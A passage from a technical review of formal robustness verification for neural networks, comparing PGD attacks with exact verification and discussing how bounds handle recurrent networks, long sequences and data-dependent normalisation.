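|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 20% |

At ε = 0.4, PGD would have given a robust accuracy of 60.8%, when the true figure was 51.0%. PGD was much more likely to miss an error when the smallest harmful change was close to ε, where few starting points lead to an error. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a network could therefore look more robust than it is if training moved its adversarial examples to just inside the budget.

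Exact verification was feasible because most ReLUs couldn't switch between active and inactive. The network for ε = 0.1 had 4,804 ReLUs, but on average only 121 were undetermined for a given image, and verification took 3.5 seconds. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture had 546 undetermined ReLUs and took 136 seconds per image. Verification reached the 20-minute limit on some images, so this network's error rate is known only to lie between 4.21% and 7.21%.

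This method doesn't work for LSTMs, because sigmoid and tanh are curved. It could in principle handle a recurrent network built from ReLUs. But 64 hidden units over 500 time steps amount to 32,000 ReLUs, and the bounds would loosen and leave many of them undetermined.

### Long sequences and data-dependent normalisation

These proofs cover only short sequences. DeepPrism's longest digit sequence has seven time steps, whereas the state-space models discussed earlier process the same digits in 784. The longest sequences in Lin and Hong's tests have 45 time steps, and refinement already verified few additional inputs at that length. There are no published results for any of these recurrent verifiers on state-space models.

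Normalisation is easy to include if its constants are fixed. Batch normalisation, for example, is linear after training. The CERN pipeline is harder because the attacker can change the mean and standard deviation it uses. POPQORN, PROVER, DeepPrism and Lin and Hong's method provide no bounds for this operation.

Plain intervals are a poor substitute because they treat the reading, the mean and the standard deviation as independent. Suppose a window has readings 1, 2 and 3, each of which may change by up to 0.1. The rescaled third reading can vary only between about 1.14 and 1.30, but interval propagation gives a range from 0.81 to 1.84, more than six times as wide.

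One valid workaround is to calculate the true range of each rescaled value separately and certify every combination of values within those ranges. Many of these combinations are impossible. Including them makes the proof more likely to fail, but a successful proof is still valid because a label that is stable over the larger set is also stable over the possible combinations. In an attack, by contrast, including impossible combinations can make the result invalid.
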